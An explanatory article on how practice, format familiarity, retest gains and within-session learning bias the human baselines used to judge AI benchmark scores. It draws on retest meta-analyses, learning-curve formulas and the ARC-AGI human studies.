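# Practice, format familiarity and learning effects in human baselines for AI tests

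## What does it mean to test people cold, and why does it matter when they are compared with AI?

A human baseline is the score of a group of people on the same test that an AI system takes, used as a comparison for the system's score. A claim that a model has reached "human level" on a test needs such a baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), describes the usual method. A large sample of people does the tasks that the AI did, with the same instructions, worked examples (if any), response format and access to tools. The analyst then calculates the percentage of those people the system outperformed.

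To test people cold, or at first contact, is to test them with no earlier experience of a test's items, format or interface. This matters in comparisons with AI because people and models can take a test under the same conditions but with very different earlier experience. The people have often never seen the type of puzzle, the software or the answer format (the form a response must take, such as multiple choice, free text or a coloured grid), while the model may have trained on thousands of similar items. The opposite of testing cold is format familiarity, which means earlier experience with a type of item, an answer format or an interface, as distinct from knowing the answers. Psychologists have studied its effects for decades, because schools and employers had to worry about practised test-takers long before anyone tested a language model.

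### One puzzle, two test-takers

For their paper *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,729 people online to solve puzzles from ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzle benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid. There are no answer options, so the solver builds the answer in an on-screen editor. The editor opens on a black three-by-three grid and has menus for the grid's height and width, a colour palette, and tools for copying, pasting, filling an area, undoing and starting again.

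These people did not come to the scored puzzles entirely cold. LeGris and colleagues first gave them a tutorial on using the interface, which included one easy, unscored practice puzzle that they had to solve before going on. They then took a comprehension quiz, with unlimited tries, before moving on to five scored puzzles (ten for some early participants), with three attempts at each. For anyone who had never seen such a puzzle before, the practice puzzle was their only preparation.

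A language model usually receives the same puzzle as text, in rows of digits from 0 to 9 that each stand for a colour. It answers in rows of digits too, so it has no editor to learn. The people have had one warm-up puzzle, but the model may have been trained on a great many similar puzzles, and the number is unknown. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given only digits, referred to "green" and "magenta" in its reasoning. These names matched the benchmark's own colour code, which the prompt had not mentioned. They infer that the benchmark was well represented in the model's training data, but say they cannot measure how much this helps.

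### Four things a test-taker can learn

"Practice" is too coarse a word for what separates these two test-takers. Before or during a test, a person or a model can learn at least four different things:

1. How to work the interface. In the grid editor, this means finding the menu that sets the grid's size, or discovering that the fill tool saves colouring forty cells one by one.
2. What counts as an answer. The scoring accepts only a grid that matches the solution in every cell. A grid with the right pattern and one row too many earns nothing, and neither does a correct explanation in words.
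3. Strategies for the item type. Somebody who has solved twenty of these puzzles may look for symmetry, count the objects and compare the sizes of the input and output grids before doing anything else. On a multiple-choice exam the equivalents are crossing out weak options and knowing when to guess.
4. The answers themselves, meaning the solutions to particular items that the test-taker has already met.

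Testing specialists call the ability a test is meant to measure its "construct". The construct seldom includes the interface or the rules for a valid answer. A glossary from NCME, the US National Council on Measurement in Education, defines an accessible test as one that lets as many people as possible show where they stand on the construct, unhindered by irrelevant features of the items. The National Academies, drawing on the psychologist Samuel Messick, point out that familiarising students with a format may make their scores more valid by easing anxiety that had been holding some scores down. On this view, a rise in scores after practice can correct earlier scores that were too low.

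Knowledge of the answers is at the other end, because recalling a solution is no evidence of an ability to find one. But recall is sometimes part of what a test is meant to measure. A chemistry exam is meant to measure knowledge of chemical facts, so only memory of that exam's answer key is irrelevant to the ability being tested.

Strategies cause most of the trouble, because whether people should bring them to a test depends on what the test is for. If the claim is about coping with something new, strategies drilled in beforehand substitute for the ability the designers wanted to measure. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) takes this position in *ARC-AGI-3* about its newest benchmark, a set of small interactive games. Its official ranking aims to cover only systems that nobody has specially prepared for the games, which the foundation likens to a person walking into its testing centre for the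 first time. But if the claim is that a system can read X-rays as well as a radiologist, a baseline of people who had never read one would be useless, since the strategies are a large part of the skill. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) accordingly bases the choice between novices, experts and a mixture on the aim of the comparison. It also notes that some published comparisons do not report how much expertise the human participants had, so readers cannot tell what sort of baseline was used.

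Whether to explain the goal and the interface beforehand depends on what the test is meant to measure. Players of the games in *ARC-AGI-3* aren't told the goal, because working out what counts as winning is part of what the foundation wants to measure. Likewise, when a test measures whether an AI agent can operate unfamiliar office software, using the interface is the skill being tested.

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "human-level" AI, which matches people's accuracy, from "human-like" AI, which shows similar patterns of error and uncertainty. A person's slip with the grid editor lowers the baseline score used to judge a human-level claim. The slip is a bigger problem for a human-like claim, because it enters the data as though it were a feature of human reasoning, and a model that never makes it looks less human.

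### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists have older terms for this problem, competence and performance, which *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies to comparisons of people with AI. Competence is what a system knows, meaning the internal rules and states that explain a capacity. Performance is what the system does when someone prompts it to show that knowledge. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to explain why fluent speakers stumble over long sentences whose grammar they know. They stumble because their working memory runs out, and Firestone calls this kind of obstacle a performance constraint.

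The distinction between competence and performance does not excuse every failure, so researchers who suspect a constraint should remove it and test again. Firestone gives two main examples, with different results. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. When psychologists removed the need for motor control and showed infants objects that rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, the infants stared longer at the floating ones. This suggests that they had expected those objects to fall, and it narrows the difference between them and adults. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers never learn to speak. Researchers removed the vocal obstacle by teaching one chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He still failed to acquire its grammar, which strengthened the case for a real difference in competence.

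Firestone wrote mainly about machines that fail where people succeed, and proposed three ways to make such comparisons "species-fair": put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each side a version of the task that suits it. The argument also applies to people who fail. Someone who has grasped the rule of a grid puzzle but cannot find the menu for the grid's size is in the same position as the baby with the toy.

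It is hard, though, to decide how much help people can get before it creates the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence as a system's capacity to meet a standard of success "under ideal conditions". Five minutes with the grid editor plausibly brings a person closer to ideal conditions, while fifty hours of coaching on grid puzzles probably creates a new ability. There is no sharp boundary between the two, and much of the disagreement over how to prepare a human group is about where to draw the line.

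LeGris and colleagues use "competence" in another sense, to mean whether any person can solve a puzzle in principle. They treat the average score as a fact about paid internet workers at a certain rate of pay. That is a reasonable reading of an average, but their approach measures what the best of about ten people can do rather than what one person knows. If one participant in ten solves a puzzle, that is little evidence of the other nine's competence.

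### Auxiliary task demands

An auxiliary task demand is something a test requires that is not part of the ability it is supposed to measure. The term comes from developmental psychology, and Hu and Frank (2024) apply it to AI in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They distinguish these demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make the arithmetic in a test harder, while turning the same sums into word problems changes only the auxiliary demands. A person who calculates well but reads English slowly would lose marks on the word problems because of their reading.

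In Hu and Frank's example for models, a researcher who wants to test grammar can show a model two sentences, one of them ungrammatical, and ask it to reply "1" or "2" for the better one. The researcher can also skip the question and check which sentence the model assigns the higher probability. Both methods are meant to test the same knowledge, but the first also requires the model to interpret a question about language and give its answer as a digit. Hu and Frank found that methods with greater demands of this kind gave lower scores, and that the gap was widest for models that were smaller or had trained for less time.

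Something similar happens with grid puzzles when models receive them as pictures. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models simpler puzzles similar to ARC-AGI and asked for both the answer grid and the rule in words. OpenAI's o3 model stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced a correct grid for only 29.2%. People got 73% of the grids right at the first attempt, but the experimenters had collected their written rules only for correct grids, so it is impossible to tell how many of the failures came from people who had found the rule and then made a mistake in the grid.

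An unfamiliar format is an auxiliary demand that shrinks with practice. A person who is new to the fill tool gets better at using it, so the same test can impose a heavy demand on a newcomer and almost none on somebody in their second session. Practice does not reduce every auxiliary demand, since a colour-blind person who does more puzzles gets no better at telling red cells from green ones.

### The bias can run either way

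If people are tested cold on a format the model has trained on, the human baseline is too low for most purposes and the model looks better than it should. This is the more obvious worry, and it applies to the grid puzzles.

A comparison can also be unfair to the AI, when the people are prepared for the test and the models are not. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, where the verb has to agree with a subject many words earlier. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) had found that people handled the hard cases better than language models did. Lampinen (2023) pointed out that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received the test sentences with no orientation. When Lampinen put a few worked examples into the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, including on sentences with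 deeper nesting than any the people had faced. The original difference was partly due to the people having been better prepared for the task.

A few examples in a prompt may not be equivalent to a training session for people, since they may have given the models more than orientation, or less. Lampinen meant them as a rough match, which is still a better basis for comparison than training only one side. A model's harness, the software around it that feeds it observations, stores its history and carries out its actions, raises the same doubt. A developer can write so much advice about a particular test into a harness that it amounts to coaching.

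People also bring preparation that no experimenter gave them. An adult who sees a coloured grid has had decades of practice at seeing objects, while a model reading rows of digits has had nothing quite like it. People are therefore only ever unprepared in particular respects, and a useful report of a human baseline specifies which ones.

### Terms for measuring practice

Studies of practice usually report an effect size, written d, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average:

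d = (average after practice − average before practice) / standard deviation

Suppose people who take a test cold average 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10, and practice raises the average to 55, so d is 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, an AI system that scores 50 outperforms half of the unpractised people but only about 31% of the practised ones.

The retest effect, or practice effect, is the rise in score when the same people retake a test or take an equally hard version of it. Within-session learning is improvement from earlier to later items in a single sitting. It is harder to isolate because people also tire, and because later items may be easier or harder than earlier ones unless the researcher shuffles the order. A plateau is the level at which further practice no longer raises the score appreciably. Scores that level off at the very top of the scale may not show a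 true plateau, since people may still be improving in ways the test can't measure.

An alternate form of a test has different items of equal difficulty. Somebody who retakes the identical test can benefit from all four kinds of learning, including memory of the answers. An alternate form removes only the benefit of remembering answers, so comparing the gains from the two kinds of retest gives a rough estimate of how much that memory contributes.

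## How much do people's scores rise when they take a test again?

People who retake a test of cognitive ability score higher, on average, than they did the first time, and they gain more if they see the same items again. Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, report mean gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations for an identical test and 0.22 to 0.23 for an alternate form. They took these figures from several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies.

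*Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007), prompted by concern about applicants who take a selection test twice, combined 50 studies with 134,436 participants and found an adjusted average gain of 0.26. Gains were larger when people took the identical form or also had coaching. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) pooled 122 studies with 153,185 participants and followed scores over up to four sittings. *Scoring Higher the Second Time Around* (Calamia, Markon and Tranel, 2012) analyzed nearly 1,600 effect sizes from tests that clinicians use to check memory, attention and similar functions. Gains on those clinical tests ranged from 0.16 to 0.34 depending on the domain, according to *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests* (Scharfen, Jansen and Holling, 2018).

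*Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* (Scharfen, Blum and Holling, 2018) reports that the gain at the first retest ranged from 0.23 to 0.42 across these three meta-analyses and an older one from 1984. Sommer and Arendasy's figures for alternate and identical forms are at the two ends of that range, so the choice of form may explain much of the spread.

Scores also rise in field studies of real applicants. Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr (2002), in *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting*, followed 4,726 candidates for law enforcement jobs who retook identical tests. Their scores on both the cognitive and oral communication tests rose at the second sitting and again at the third. In *Retest Effects in Operational Selection Settings* (2005), repeat candidates gained half a standard deviation on a cognitive ability test and a third of a standard deviation on tests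 of knowledge and situational judgement. Some of the gain is probably regression to the mean, because people tend to retake a selection test after a disappointing score, and some of those scores were low only because of a bad day.

Wing's *Practice Effects with Traditional Mental Test Items*, an older study of applicants to a US federal employment programme for graduates, avoids this problem. The test battery had an extra part, which could be a second version of one of the five ability tests the applicants were already taking. Versions were assigned at random, so nobody took a second one because of an earlier failure. Scores still rose by a small but consistent amount from the first version to the second.

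The largest recent estimate is well above all of these. In *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026) tested 203 people three times and found that overall performance rose by two thirds of a standard deviation, or about 10 IQ points, with each retest. The gain may be this large partly because the overall score combined four kinds of ability. When scores from several tests are added together, the gains add up in full but each person's highs and lows partly cancel, so the same improvement is larger relative to the spread of scores.

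### What the gains mean as percentiles

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.23 standard deviations moves a person from the median to about the 59th percentile of first-time scores, and a gain of 0.40 to about the 66th. The last column below gives the share of people an AI system would outscore if it scored exactly at their first-time average but they had already taken the test at least once.

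| Kind of retest | Gain (standard deviations) | New percentile of a median person | Share of retested people the system outscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate form, second sitting | 0.22–0.23 | 59th | 41% |
| Identical form, second sitting | 0.37–0.42 | 64th–66th | 34–36% |
| Working memory tests, second sitting | 0.28 | 61st | 39% |
| Working memory tests, third sitting | 0.51 | 70th | 30% |
| Working memory tests, fourth sitting | 0.81 | 79th | 21% |

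These conversions assume that practice raises everyone's score by the same amount, which is only roughly true. AI benchmarks usually report the percentage of items solved, so the effect in points depends on how much people's scores vary. On a test where people average 60% with a standard deviation of 20 points, a gain of 0.23 standard deviations is about 5 points and a gain of 0.40 is 8.

These effects are small by the usual conventions in psychology, but they can be large enough to hide a real change. *Correction for retest effects across repeated measures of cognitive functioning* (Racine, Gou and colleagues, 2018) reports on 560 older patients who were tested before major surgery and several times in the following 18 months. The patients' raw scores seemed to hold steady or even improve after surgery. Racine and colleagues also retested 118 similar people who had no surgery. When they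 subtracted that group's average gain, the surgical patients showed a sharp decline followed by a recovery.

Their study also compared patients who became delirious after surgery with patients who did not. The result was much the same with or without the correction, because both groups had had equal practice and its effect largely cancelled out. Practice effects can't be expected to cancel out in a comparison between people and an AI system.

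### What makes the gain larger or smaller

#### The number of sittings

Scores usually rise most at the first retest and less at later ones. In the broad meta-analysis of ability tests, Scharfen and colleagues found no further rise after the third sitting. Scores on tests of working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, seem to level off a little later. In the working memory meta-analysis, which covered 68 studies, Scharfen and colleagues found average gains over the first sitting of 0.28 at the second, 0.51 at the third and 0.81 at the fourth. The averages rose slightly after that, but the gains between consecutive sittings were no longer distinguishable from zero.

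The figure for the fourth sitting is less certain than the figure for the second. It comes from 16 samples instead of 95, and three of the 16 were from training studies, so people in them may have done more than retake the test. Pallentin and colleagues found a straight-line rise over three sittings, but three sittings can't show whether scores level off after the third.

#### Speed

Scores may level off while people are still getting faster. Scharfen and colleagues' meta-analysis of response times on tests of mental speed covered 36 studies and 21,810 people. One study supplied 19,330 of those people, but leaving it out made little difference. The tests included the Stroop task, in which a person names the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Compared with the first sitting, response times fell by 0.24 standard deviations at the second, 0.37 at the third and 0.50 at the fourth,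 with no sign of levelling off.

People improved more on more complex tasks. When they only had to react to a signal, response times fell by about 0.11 standard deviations at the second sitting and hardly at all after that. When they had to choose, compare or hold back a response, times fell by 0.27 standard deviations at the second sitting and 0.43 by the third. One likely explanation is that a simple task leaves little to misunderstand and no strategy to discover. Scharfen and colleagues also point out that few of the studies went beyond two sittings, so the finding that gains did not plateau is tentative.

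#### The interval between sittings

Gains shrink slowly as the interval between tests grows. Scharfen and colleagues estimated that gains in response time shrink by only about 0.05 standard deviations per year of delay, which would leave some benefit for roughly five years. For test scores, studies cited in the working-memory meta-analysis estimate that the gain takes anywhere from two to thirteen years to vanish.

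In *Beyond retest gains*, Fankhauser, Cattaneo and colleagues (2026) gave the same one-hour set of tests to 442 healthy adults in 2018, 2021 and 2025. After allowing for ageing, they estimated that retesting raised scores by 0.27 at the second wave and 0.36 at the third, on a standardised scale. The later estimate is much less precise, and both depend on the statistical model used to separate practice from ageing, since every participant grew older and more practised at the same time. Even so, participants kept some advantage over newcomers after three years away. An online participant who did a similar puzzle study last year may also have an advantage from practice.

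#### The type of ability

Pallentin and colleagues found the largest gains on memory tasks and the smallest on creativity. Gains also varied widely within working memory. On memory-updating tasks, in which people hold several items in mind and change them according to a series of instructions, the gain at the second sitting was 0.40. On tasks such as repeating a list of digits backwards, it was 0.12. Part of this gap may arise because the updating studies mostly reused identical tests. Another reason may be that most people understand at once how to repeat digits backwards, but not how to do an updating task.

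#### How similar the items are

On average, using an alternate form for the retest cuts the gain by nearly half, but the size of the reduction depends on what the test's designers changed. Sommer and Arendasy distinguish the features that determine how an item is solved from surface features that don't affect its difficulty. In a symbol puzzle, for example, the rule that each row contains one more symbol than the last determines the solution, while the symbols' shape and color are surface features. They report that when an alternate form changes only surface features, people often gain almost as much as they would on an identical test.

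The difference in score gains between identical and alternate forms is a poor measure of how many answers people remember. Someone who sees the same rule in new colours has no old answer to recall, but still knows what kind of rule to look for. A good deal of the gain that looks like memory for answers must therefore come from having learned the method.

The working-memory meta-analysis fits this reading. The gain was 0.30 with alternate forms and 0.32 with identical ones, which is no real difference. Many of the alternate forms came from the n-back task, in which people watch a stream of letters and respond whenever one matches the letter a set number of steps earlier. A new form of that task is usually just a new string of letters. However, the evidence is incomplete, since nearly half of the results came from studies that did not report which kind of form they used.

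### Why do scores rise?

The cause of the gain determines whether the first or the second score is the better measure of what people can do. Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad (2007), in *An examination of psychometric bias due to retesting on cognitive ability tests*, sorted the possible causes into groups that later researchers have largely kept:

1. The ability itself has grown. Taking the test was a form of training, and the higher score is as valid as the first one.
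2. Irrelevant obstacles have shrunk. The test-taker is less anxious, knows the format and no longer misreads the rules, so the second score is more valid than the first.
3. The test-taker has picked up skills or memories that are specific to this test. The second score is then less valid as a measure of the broader ability.

#### Has the ability grown?

Better reasoning is the least likely explanation for higher scores on retaken tests of general reasoning. An hour with a test is very little training for something so broad, and if reasoning had improved, scores on other reasoning tests should rise too. Sommer and Arendasy report that they don't seem to; the gains are limited to the narrow skill that the test exercised.

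On tests of learned material, however, a higher score the second time can reflect real learning. Fehringer (2023), in *Different Perspectives on Retest Effects in the Context of Spatial Thinking*, points out that remembering the items counts as a real improvement if the aim was to learn pairs of words. Candidates who fail a knowledge test can also study before retaking it, which may be why scores on the knowledge test in *Retest Effects in Operational Selection Settings* were more valid at the second attempt than at the first.

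#### Do people simply become less anxious?

In *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects in Cognitive Ability*, Jendryczko, Scharfen and Holling (2019) measured how much of the gain comes from falling anxiety. They analysed the results of 225 people, mostly students, who took seven online tests three or four days apart. Each item showed a four-by-four grid of symbols with the last cell missing, and participants had to choose the missing symbols from 16 options. Every test used new items of matched difficulty. Before the first test, the researchers explained all the rules that could govern a grid and made participants pass an exercise on each.

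Participants also rated their fear of failure before every test. In the first test, anxious people did worse than their ability predicted on six of the 13 items, and in the second on four. From the third test onwards, anxiety had no significant overall effect.

The average score rose from 7.7 items at the first sitting to 9.9 at the fourth and then stayed about level. Scores rose most between the first two sittings, when the effect of anxiety also fell most. But they rose again between the third and fourth, after anxiety had stopped affecting them, so anxiety can explain only part of the gain. The estimated gain at the first retest was 0.72, but this comes from a statistical model of the underlying ability, so it isn't directly comparable with the much smaller raw-score gains in the meta-analyses. Raw scores rose by about 0.73 of the first sitting's standard deviation between the first and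 fourth sittings, close to the average gain for working memory.

This study also has limitations. Nothing important depended on the results, so participants had less to fear than job applicants do. The researchers also excluded 51 people who kept getting perfect scores, and the seven versions of the test did not appear to be strictly equivalent. Still, the study shows that people benefited from having taken the test before, even after a thorough explanation of the rules with a compulsory exercise on each.

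#### Have people learned how to do this particular test?

Most of the remaining evidence points to strategy. Sommer and Arendasy favour an account in which test-takers try various ways of solving items and keep track of which ones work and how quickly. Keeping track takes spare mental capacity, which people have only on items they have about a 70% chance or better of solving. Over many such items, they shift towards the better methods.

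The account predicts that more able people should learn more and gain more, because they find more of the items easy. Some research has found that they do, but Pallentin and colleagues found that people improved at much the same rate whatever their initial ability. The account also predicts smaller gains after an adaptive test, which chooses items that each person has about an even chance of solving and so leaves everyone with less spare capacity. People who take an adaptive test first do gain less at the retest.

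Researchers have also seen test-takers change their strategies. Fehringer cites earlier studies of Raven's matrices, a widely used test in which people choose the piece that completes a pattern. Test-takers in those studies learned to concentrate on the relevant parts of the figures. Fehringer's own study tracked the eyes of 141 people during a test of spatial thinking and found a similar shift of attention within a single sitting. The working-memory meta-analysis describes an experiment by Dunning and Holmes (2014) in which more people grouped or pictured items at the retest than at the first test. These changes don't require people to have become more intelligent, and they can happen without feedback on the answers.

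Researchers agree less about how retesting changes what the scores measure. Lievens and colleagues studied 941 candidates in a high-stakes selection procedure and found that retest scores reflected general intelligence less and memory more. Sommer and Arendasy cite other studies in which retesting neither distorted individual items nor changed how the tests related to general intelligence. They take this as a sign that a narrow skill had improved while broader abilities stayed the same.

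*Retest Effects in Operational Selection Settings* provides the most practical evidence because it compared test results with later academic performance. People who passed at the first attempt later did better than people who reached the same score at the second, so at least some of the retest gain did not carry over to the studies that the test was meant to predict. Overall, the evidence suggests that falling anxiety and growing familiarity help most at the first retest, and that test-specific skill accounts for much of the rest of the gain.

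### How far do these figures apply to AI baselines?

The people in an AI baseline usually take the test once, so the published human score is normally a first-attempt score. The retest studies suggest how much higher the same people would score on a second or third attempt. However, those studies cover intelligence, selection and clinical tests, so applying their numbers to AI benchmarks takes some guesswork.

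The alternate-form figure of about 0.23 is the natural one to start from when a model has trained on similar items but not on the test items themselves, though it could easily be too low. If the training items follow the same rules as the test items and differ only in their colours and shapes, the evidence on surface features suggests a figure nearer 0.40. The grid editor in ARC-AGI also makes the task more complex than most ability tests, and gains in the response-time studies were more than twice as large for complex tasks as for simple ones.

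Other considerations lower the estimate. A group that already solves nearly everything has little room to improve. If strategy refinement works as Sommer and Arendasy describe, people also learn little from items that are far too hard for them, and many benchmark items are hard by design. People also get little practice in a typical baseline study. A first sitting of five grid puzzles gives them less to learn from than the hour-long batteries behind some of the retest figures. For a new kind of puzzle, a reasonable guess is a gain of 0.2 to 0.5 at a second sitting, but there is a real chance that the true figure lies outside that range.

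Even an accurate figure for the gain from a second sitting would not make people's scores comparable to those of a model that has trained on thousands of items, because retesting is a mild form of preparation. Sommer and Arendasy give average gains of 0.33 to 0.64 for coaching, where an instructor teaches strategies and gives feedback, and report that scores rise notably further when coaching is combined with practice on sample items. Repetition alone stops helping at the third or fourth sitting, but a person with a good teacher might improve well beyond that plateau.

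Retest gains matter most when a system's score is close to the human average. If people's scores rose by 0.40 standard deviations, a system that had only matched their first-time average would outscore about a third of them. A system two standard deviations above that average outscores about 98% of unpractised people, and would still outscore about 95% after the same gain.

A benchmark team can measure this rise, rather than guess it, by inviting some participants back to take an alternate form of the test, much as Racine and colleagues did with their 118 people who had no surgery. Those who return may be more able or more motivated than those who don't, so the team should compare their second scores with their own first scores, not with the whole original group's average.

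## How fast do people learn during a single session?

People start to improve during their first session. Someone confused by the first item of an unfamiliar test has often worked out what the items are like by the fourth, and a baseline score averages the confused answers with the later ones. How much this lowers the average depends on how quickly people learn and how many items they get.

Psychologists have mostly studied the speed of learning with tasks that people repeat many times, and they have measured response times more than accuracy. The usual formulas for learning curves come from this work. There is less evidence about how accuracy changes within one sitting of a new test. In one experiment, people improved only if they were told whether each answer was right.

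### Two formulas for a learning curve

Practice makes people faster, but each extra trial usually helps less than the one before. Two formulas describe this pattern:

Power curve: T = A + B × N^(−r)

Exponential curve: T = A + B × e^(−rN)

T is the average response time on trial N. A is the plateau, B is roughly how much slower a beginner is than the plateau, and r is the rate of learning.

On an exponential curve, every trial removes the same share of the remaining improvement. A learner who starts ten seconds above the plateau and removes a fifth of the gap each time is eight seconds above it after one trial and 6.4 seconds after two. On a power curve, the share shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of trials, so learning starts very fast and then continues slowly for a long time.

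For years psychologists preferred the power curve. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) traces this preference largely to Newell and Rosenbloom, who in 1981 compared the power and exponential curves on 15 experiments and found that the power curve fitted all 15 better. But they had first averaged each experiment's results across participants. In 2000 Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted curves to individual people in 17 data sets, on tasks such as visual search and mental arithmetic, and the exponential curve fitted most of them better.

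Both results can be right, because averaging changes the shape of a curve. Suppose two learners start equally far from their plateaus, and one closes half of the remaining gap on every trial while the other closes a tenth. Their average gap shrinks by 30% on the first trial but by only about 10% on the eleventh, because by then the fast learner has almost nothing left to gain. The average therefore slows down as a power curve does, even though both learners follow exponential curves. R. B. Anderson found the same effect in an extensive simulation study, which *Power laws of learning and forgetting* cites as a way to reconcile the two camps.

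Evans and colleagues reanalysed the 17 data sets with a method that allows for some formulas being more flexible than others, and they added a parameter for a slow start. The method favoured an exponential curve in 15 of the 17 sets, and the best formula included the slow start in 13. Three of the four researchers had written the 2000 paper, so this was not an independent check, but their method did favour a power curve for two sets of mental arithmetic data.

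Learning can start slowly when people change their method. In one task, people check sums such as F + 9 = O by counting nine letters on from F. After enough repetitions they remember the answer instead, and their times can drop suddenly. Evans and colleagues report such drops in 71% of the practice series from one experiment with this kind of task, though averaging across people can hide them in a smooth curve.

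The choice of formula matters most when estimating the plateau from a short period of practice. For one person learning a complicated sequence of key presses, the exponential curve gave an eventual typical time of 1.71 seconds, while the power curve gave 0.11 seconds, which is implausibly fast for a whole sequence. A benchmark team that fitted a power curve to its group's average could similarly overestimate how good people would eventually become.

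These curves may not apply directly to AI tests. They describe how quickly people give correct answers, and Evans and colleagues excluded wrong ones. Many of the tasks also repeated the same items, while each ARC-AGI puzzle has its own rule, so people can't get faster by remembering an earlier answer. The general pattern of large early gains that then shrink probably still applies, perhaps preceded by a few items with very little improvement.

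### Why short sessions understate the plateau

A baseline is usually the share of items that people solve. Suppose somebody has a 50% chance of solving the first item, 60% for the second and 70% for every item after that. Over five items, the expected score is (50 + 60 + 70 + 70 + 70) / 5 = 64%. Over twenty items, it is 68.5%.

The person is equally able in both sessions and loses the same 30 points at the start, 20 on the first item and 10 on the second. The longer session spreads the loss over more items:

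session average = plateau − (total early shortfall / number of items)

This person learns very quickly. The table also includes a slower learner, who likewise starts at 50% and approaches 70%, but closes only a fifth of the remaining gap with each item.

| Items in the session | Fast learner's average | Slow learner's average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.0% | 56.6% |
| 10 | 67.0% | 61.1% |
| 20 | 68.5% | 65.1% |
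| 40 | 69.3% | 67.5% |

An AI system that solved 66% of the items would beat a group of fast learners given five items each but lose to the same group given twenty. It would beat slow learners given twenty items but lose to them if they had forty. If learning has a slow start that lasts longer than five items, a five-item session will show no improvement, and the researcher may conclude that there was nothing to learn.

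Leaving the first few items out of the score removes most of the learning effect for fast learners, but less of it for slow ones. It also discards much of the data when each person has only five items.

### Five puzzles and three attempts

In a large study by LeGris and colleagues, 1,729 people worked on ARC-AGI grid puzzles in short sessions. The study used two public sets of 400 puzzles each, with 783 people working on the "training" set and 946 on the harder "evaluation" set. Each person got a random selection from one set, and an average of 10 to 12 people tried each puzzle. Participants earned $10, plus a possible $1 bonus for solving one randomly chosen puzzle and describing the solution adequately.

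An animation demonstrated the grid editor on one puzzle, and people then got the same puzzle as unscored practice. This taught them to use the tools but gave them little practice at finding an unknown rule. The scored puzzles had no time limit, and sessions averaged 23 minutes on the training set and 29 on the evaluation set.

After each of their three attempts at a puzzle, people found out only whether their grid was right. They also had to write their rule down in words before they got feedback on the first attempt, which may have prompted some of them to think harder about the rule.

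In an earlier, smaller study, *Fast and flexible*, Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021) gave 95 people ten puzzles each from a selection of 40, using much the same editor, tutorial and rules.

| Study and puzzles | People | Puzzles each | Solved on 1st attempt | Within 2 attempts | Within 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeGris and colleagues, evaluation set | 946 | 5 | 47.8% | 60.2% | 64.2% |
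| LeGris and colleagues, training set | 783 | 5 (10 for the first 241 people) | 59.9% | 72.6% | 76.2% |
| Johnson and colleagues, 40 training puzzles | 95 | 10 | not given | not given | 83.8% |

#### What the extra attempts measure

The rise from 47.8% to 64.2% reflects how often people solve a puzzle on another try after getting it wrong. It is not a learning curve across the session, because it doesn't measure whether people do better on later puzzles than on earlier ones.

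Even within a puzzle, the rise mixes learning from feedback with the benefit of extra guesses. Someone torn between two rules, one of them right, will succeed half the time on the first attempt and every time by the second, perhaps having learned only which guess was wrong. Another person may have the right rule but miscolour one cell, then find the mistake after being told the answer is wrong. A third may realise that the whole idea was mistaken and come up with a better one. All three add equally to the 12-point rise between the first and second attempts.

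On the evaluation set, people solved about 24% of the puzzles they had first failed on their second attempt, and about 10% of the remaining ones on their third. The drop doesn't show that learning had stopped, because puzzles still unsolved after two attempts tend to be harder and to be attempted by weaker solvers. To separate the effect of feedback from that of extra guesses, a researcher could let a second group submit three different answers at once, without feedback between them. Any advantage for the group that received feedback after each attempt would then come from the feedback.

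A second attempt raised people's success on the evaluation set by 25.9% in relative terms, against 9.1% for a solver built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. LeGris and colleagues take this as evidence that people correct themselves better than machines. However, people knew that their first answer was wrong, and the solver did not use that information. It generated about 8,000 candidate programs and submitted the two most common outputs as its two answers.

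#### Did people improve from puzzle to puzzle?

The 2024 paper breaks success down by attempt, by puzzle and by person, but not by whether a puzzle came first or fifth. Its average could therefore lie well below what the same people would score after ten more puzzles, or very close to it. (The fast learner in the invented example also averages 64% over five items, but that is a coincidence and no evidence that the real plateau is 70%.)

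LeGris and colleagues chose each person's puzzles at random and released every submission, so we should be able to settle the question from their data. The evaluation set has about 800 results for each of the five positions in the puzzle order. By a rough calculation, that is enough to detect a difference of five points or more between the first puzzle and the last.

Dropouts make the average score uncertain. On the evaluation set, 242 of the 946 participants left incomplete data, and 13.3% of the expected puzzle results are missing. LeGris and colleagues simulated a three-attempt average of 55.9% if these participants had failed every puzzle they skipped, and 68.9% if they had solved them all. This range is wider than the error that a short session causes for the fast learner in the example.

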